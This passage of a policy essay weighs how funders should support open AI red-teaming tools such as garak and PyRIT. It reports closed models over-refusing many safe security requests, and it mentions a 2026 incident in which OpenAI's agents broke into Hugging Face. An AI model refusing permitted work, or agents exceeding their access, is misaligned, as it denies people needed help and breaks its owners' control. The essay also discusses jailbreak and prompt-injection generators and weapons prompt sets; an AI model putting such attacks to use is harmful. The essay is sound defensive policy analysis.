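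Whether these laws cover attacks on AI models depends first on the crimes they refer to, which concern computers and data rather than harmful text. In Britain the main one is unauthorised access. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account already has permission to use the service, so breaking the usage policy looks more like a breach of contract, though a prosecutor might argue otherwise. Prompt injection that makes an assistant reveal a stranger's messages is much closer to unauthorised access. Section 3A covers articles that assist an offence, so it could also apply to a jailbreak if the supplier intended it to help someone write ransomware.

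British and German law also differ on whether a prompt can be a tool. A text file of prompts is data in electronic form, so it can be an "article" under the British law. The German section requires a program, a term that fits garak or PyRIT better than a text prompt. This is a reading of the statutes, as courts don't appear to have settled how either law applies to jailbreaks.

Recent legal proposals have mostly aimed to protect researchers. In December 2025 the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for people who find and report flaws. The German justice ministry drafted an exemption for security research in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed days later. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised legal certainty for security researchers. A defence for people who test systems would help garak's users more than its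 maintainers, who supply a tool and may never access anyone's system.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to make, possess or supply anything made or adapted for generating sexual images of children. This includes information in electronic form, which seems broad enough to cover a jailbreak written for that purpose. Honest testers could also break the law by checking whether a model produces such images. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised organisations run these tests.

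## Deciding which tools to keep maintaining

A maintainer or funder with a fixed budget has to choose between tools, and often between parts of the same tool. Several funders of open-source security or AI safety work publish their criteria, but few of those criteria deal with misuse.

### What funders ask applicants

The Sovereign Tech Agency, which the German government funds, pays for work on open software that other software depends on. Its guidance for applicants, *Sovereign Tech Fund*, lists six criteria, none of which concerns misuse: how widely other technologies use the software, how much it matters to sectors such as health care, how badly it lacks funding, how it benefits society, what work the applicants plan, and whether they have the skills to do it. In the agency's *Application Form Sovereign Tech Fund* (2024), applicants describe their users, the projects that depend on their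 code and the alternatives to it, but don't have to consider who might misuse it.

The fund also requires a free licence for all the code it supports, so it could pay for a harness or public attack modules, but not for modules restricted to approved users. A scanner like garak might not qualify at all, because the fund supports building blocks for other software and does not currently fund user-facing applications.

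The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) funds only projects that already belong to it, according to its *Technical Initiative Funding*, so garak and PyRIT would each have to join before applying. The 2024 *TI Funding Request Process* lists the questions reviewers ask, which cover the foundation's strategy, the project's standing, and the size and purpose of the request, but not misuse. OpenSSF prioritizes funding as many requests as the money allows and considers those above $100,000 separately (OpenSSF, 2024).

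The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Risk appears only under feasibility, where applicants should consider risks to the research plan. The innovation criterion counts against maintenance, since proposals should go beyond "incremental improvements to existing work".

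The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that research on new threats is eligible for funding and that funders decide on any publication restrictions case by case. Funders could therefore delay the release of a dangerous result, but the document doesn't specify when applicants should propose a delay. The institute's separate Challenge Fund pays for research on AI misuse and on attempts to bypass safeguards, according to the institute's *Grants*. The fund could also assess whether a grant would itself make misuse easier, which is a separate question.

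Two philanthropic funders come closer. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund tries to reject grants with a high chance of doing serious harm. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, an assessor scores each application from −5 to +5, so a harmful project can score worse than a useless one. The dangers it names are faster AI progress and "safety-washing" (making dangerous AI look safe). An outdated scanner that gives high pass rates could contribute to safety-washing, but the fund doesn't mention the risk of attackers using a tool.

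The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate, addresses dual use by preferring work that advances cooperation more than it advances abilities that also serve deception or manipulation. Applied to red-teaming tools, this preference would favour a better detector for static tests over a stronger attack. The foundation's *Assessment Criteria* also include how likely very similar work is to happen soon without the grant. A funder of red-teaming tools should ask how likely the harm, as well as the benefit, is to occur soon without its grant.

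A funder who adopts most of these criteria will reward popular, underfunded software and never discuss misuse. Adding one general question about misuse to the application form wouldn't help much, since applicants can truthfully answer that the tool is for defenders.

### Judging components instead of whole tools

A proposal to "maintain PyRIT for a year" is too broad to assess because it combines repairs to model connections with new attacks, and the case for one may be much stronger than the case for the other. The applicant should list the components and the work planned on each. Earlier releases stay public whatever the funder decides, so the funder should assess only the new work.

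The funder can then ask five questions about each component.

| Question | Evidence worth having | Evidence to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it and would lose it? | Organisations that ran it, fixed something and have no other tool | Stars and downloads |
| Do attackers have a ready substitute? | The same requests tried without the component | A claim that the attack is "already public" |
| Can anyone fix what it finds? | A developer who accepts reports, and a way for the fix to reach users | A general promise of responsible disclosure |
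| How severe is the worst plausible harm? | The worst goal the component can serve, on the strongest model it can reach | The average harm |
| How much work remains between its output and harm? | Grades from people who worked separately | The author's stated purpose |

For many components, the answer to the third question depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. The AI Security Institute considers most safeguards other than those trained into the model "largely infeasible" once its weights are public. Finding an attack on an open-weight model can still be worthwhile if firms using the model can protect the application around it, for example by limiting what an e-mail assistant may send.

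The funder then chooses one of five options for each component.

| Option | What the maintainers do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Full maintenance | Update the harness and attacks in public | Defenders need current attacks, and attackers gain little from them |
| Harness-only maintenance | Keep connections, scoring and reports working, but add no attacks | The machinery is useful, but new attacks would add little or cause too much harm |
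| Delayed modules | Give new attacks to affected developers and some testers first, and publish them on a set date | Developers can use the delay to fix something |
| Restricted access | Give the component only to approved users | The worst harm is severe, and few defenders need the component |
| Archiving | Stop work and display a notice that says so | Few people would lose anything |

Reviewers also need to check components in combination. A prompt set that gets only refusals may become dangerous when someone connects it to a strong adaptive attack, and a scorer that recognises correct technical answers may help an attacker find the correct one among several wrong ones. A reviewer who approves each part separately could miss these risks. So each new component should get the grade of the most harmful combination it makes possible with the rest of the package.

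Funders should first pay for useful work that would otherwise stop. Microsoft and NVIDIA can pay for basic repairs to their own tools, and their staff need some of those repairs anyway. A small grant might therefore achieve more if it paid for someone outside those companies to measure how often the current detectors are wrong. A funder can also pay in stages as a project reaches agreed milestones, as OpenSSF sometimes does. The first payment could cover the harness, and the payment for a new module could wait until someone has reviewed the module.

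### Grading the work that remains

The last of the five questions is the hardest to answer consistently. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scale for a similar problem, in which an AI model has to decide how much to help with a software flaw. The benchmark contains 430 tasks, each based on vulnerable software and divided into three phases.

In the first phase, security analysis, the model looks for a flaw and explains it. In the second, it writes a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, such as a file that crashes the program. In the third, it writes an exploit that gives an attacker something of value, such as control of a server. The benchmark treats all analysis as safe and all exploits as risky.

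Proofs of concept can be either, so three security researchers graded each one on a four-level scale called the Task Weaponization Score. A higher grade means less work remains before someone can misuse the result. The table shows how the scale could apply to attack modules.

| Grade | Proof of concept in *CyberDualEval* | Adapted to an attack module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows that the flaw exists, but misuse needs major new research | Gets a model to break a rule, but the reply is useless to an attacker |
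| 2 | Gives an attacker a limited foothold | Gives partial help that an expert would have to complete |
| 3 | Gives a dangerous capability that still needs adapting | Gives a working attack that someone must fit to a target |
| 4 | Causes harm directly, or after a trivial change | Causes harm directly, or after someone changes a name or address |

Of the 430 proofs of concept, 193 (45%) received grade 4, so calling something "only a demonstration" is little reassurance. The graders ignored stated purposes, such as research or authorised testing, and considered only what the result would let someone do next, as reviewers of attack modules should too.

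Saebo and colleagues also tested whether the grades predict anything. They asked two open-weight models to write exploits, with and without a working proof of concept to start from.

| Grade of the proof of concept | Model | Exploits without it | Exploits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 3 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
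| 4 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

The proofs of concept helped in every row, though a gain of three tasks out of 24 could be due to chance. MiMo gained less from grade 4 (five tasks) than from grade 3 (seven) because it could already complete most of the grade 4 tasks. The grade measures how close an output is to harm rather than its marginal uplift, so the procedure checks for substitutes separately.

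The scale needs other changes before it suits tools. Saebo and colleagues based their grades on the least dangerous output that still proved the flaw. Someone with an attack module can run it hundreds of times and keep the best result, so a reviewer should grade the best output the module is likely to produce. An adaptive module also has no fixed output, so its grade depends on the goal the user gives it.

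With jailbreaks, the remaining work is getting a useful answer from the model and then acting on it. A module that reliably produces fraudulent letters gets grade 4 because the letters are almost ready to send. One that produces instructions for making a weapon might get grade 2 because the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practice, even though the possible harm is vastly greater. Maintainers therefore need to grade severity separately from remaining work, because averaging the two would hide the cases that matter most.

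Nobody has tested the adapted scale. A trial could copy the design above by giving people a module's output, asking them to complete a harmless substitute task, and comparing their results with those of people who attempted the task without the output.

### Three worked decisions

The three items below are typical cases, not specific products. The answers for the weapons set rest on reasoning because no published study was available to settle them.

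| | Harness with old public prompts | Adaptive generator kept current against deployed models | Prompt set on biological or chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would lose it? | Small firms and projects built on the harness | Testers who can't build their own | A few developers and specialist institutes |
| Do attackers have a substitute? | Yes, the same prompts are online | For many jailbreaks, but seldom for prompt injection | Only a partial one |
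| Can anyone fix what it finds? | Developers have already blocked much of it | Yes for hosted models, less so for open-weight ones | Mostly for hosted models |
| Worst plausible harm | Usually limited | Theft of money or private data | Mass casualties |
| Remaining work | Grades 1 to 3 | Grades 3 and 4 | Grades 1 and 2 |
| **Decision** | **Harness-only maintenance** | **Delayed modules** | **Restricted access** |

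**The harness with old prompts** should get harness-only maintenance, mainly because collecting more prompts of the same kind would help testers little, while better detectors would improve every test. Misuse is a minor consideration because withdrawing prompts that are already online would protect almost nobody. The old prompts can stay in the package as a check for neglected systems, as long as the test report includes their age and a warning that passing them is weak evidence of resistance to newer attacks. If another open tool offered the same connections and better scoring, the money would be better spent on archiving this one and helping its users move.

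**The adaptive generator** is a harder decision because attackers and defenders both want it kept current. An attacker may not need it for ordinary computer attacks. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused only 15 of 3,870 requests, and they succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. In a smaller test, one closed model, GPT-5.6 Terra, correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests, but only 20.8% when the user claimed to be doing university coursework. The generator helps an attacker more when they need a stronger model that resists such claims, or want to take over a particular firm's assistant.

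Delaying the public release of an attack module is useful if someone uses the time to defend against the attack. Suppose a developer needs 45 days to train its hosted model against a new attack. If the maintainers publish the module immediately, users of the public tool can attack the model successfully for those 45 days. If the maintainers give the module to the developer immediately and publish it after 90 days, the attack will no longer work when those users receive it, provided that the fix holds and nobody leaks the module. (Both periods are invented.) The fix protects customers of the hosted model without requiring them to run the test themselves. But a firm that uses an open-weight model has to wait 90 days for the test, which hurts it if attackers find the same method elsewhere in the meantime. Such firms should be able to apply for a free early copy.

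The delay need only cover the parts that keep the generator current, such as an attacking model retrained on recent successes and the successful prompts themselves. Code that only implements a published method can stay public. If developers repeatedly do nothing with their early copies, the delay only holds back testers, and the maintainers should drop it. If the generator's prompts start getting the strongest models to give accurate help with weapons of mass destruction, restricted access becomes the better choice for that version.

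**The weapons prompt set** gets a low grade for remaining work, because someone who has a prompt still has much to do before they have a weapon. The decision depends on how severe the harm could be and how few people need the set. A firm can test its customer-service chatbot's safeguards by asking harmless questions that the model has been told to refuse. Developers of the most capable models need realistic prompts, but there are few such developers and an institution can check who they are.

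A scorer's reference answers are probably more dangerous than the questions, because they would help an attacker without expertise recognise accurate instructions. The answers and the specialised scorer should therefore be left out of the public harness and have tighter access than the prompts. Approved users can publish overall results without the model's replies.

Restricted access requires someone to check applicants, keep records and withdraw access. A volunteer project that can't do this should hand the set to an institution that can, or delete it. Ordinary archiving is wrong here because it leaves the set online for anyone to copy. If an earlier version is already public, the maintainers can still stop distributing it and keep updates private.

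### Objections to weighing misuse

Experts can agree on a rough estimate of misuse much more often than chance would predict, at least for software flaws. In *CyberDualEval*, two experts agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a proof of concept belonged in the lower two grades or the upper two, compared with about 54% if they had guessed in proportion to the final grades. But they gave exactly the same grade only 52.5% of the time. This partly supports maintainers who may object that misuse estimates are guesses, whereas they can see that people use their tools.

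They still disagreed on it in more than one case in six, so a borderline grade is a poor reason to withdraw something defenders depend on. When the worst possible harm is limited, the funder should give known users the benefit of the doubt. But the objection would be stronger if maintainers could point to fixes as well as downloads.

The opposite objection is that even a small chance of catastrophe should outweigh any amount of ordinary usefulness. Suppose an attack would cause $10 billion in harm. If a module raises the yearly chance of that attack by one in 100,000, the expected harm is $100,000 a year. If the increase is one in 10,000, it is $1 million. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, yet the difference could reverse the result of a net-value calculation like the one earlier.

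This is a good argument for caution with the weapons set, particularly because maintainers can publish it later but can't take it back. It goes too far as a general rule, because almost any security tool, even a better network scanner, could conceivably lead to disaster, and a missing test can also leave a dangerous weakness in place. Severe harm should outweigh usefulness when the reviewer can describe how the particular component makes that harm more likely and when most defenders can manage without public access to it. The weapons set meets both conditions, but a harness with old prompts meets neither.

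The third objection, that restriction favours large firms, is harder to answer because it is largely true. A large developer can build its own attacks and is likely to be first on any list of approved users. Restrictions on the models themselves have already hurt a legitimate defender. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, frontier models refused to help with critical parts of the defence. Saebo and colleagues report that Hugging Face switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. In the researchers' own tests, the five closed models that refused every risky request also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

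A funder can reduce this advantage by requiring, as terms of the grant, that early access be free for small organisations, that someone without a product to sell decide who gets it, and that delayed modules have a publication date no company can extend alone. These terms cost money, and a fund that requires free licences for everything can't pay for the restricted parts. If no other public or charitable funder pays for those parts, large AI companies probably will, and they would then have the most say over who gets access.
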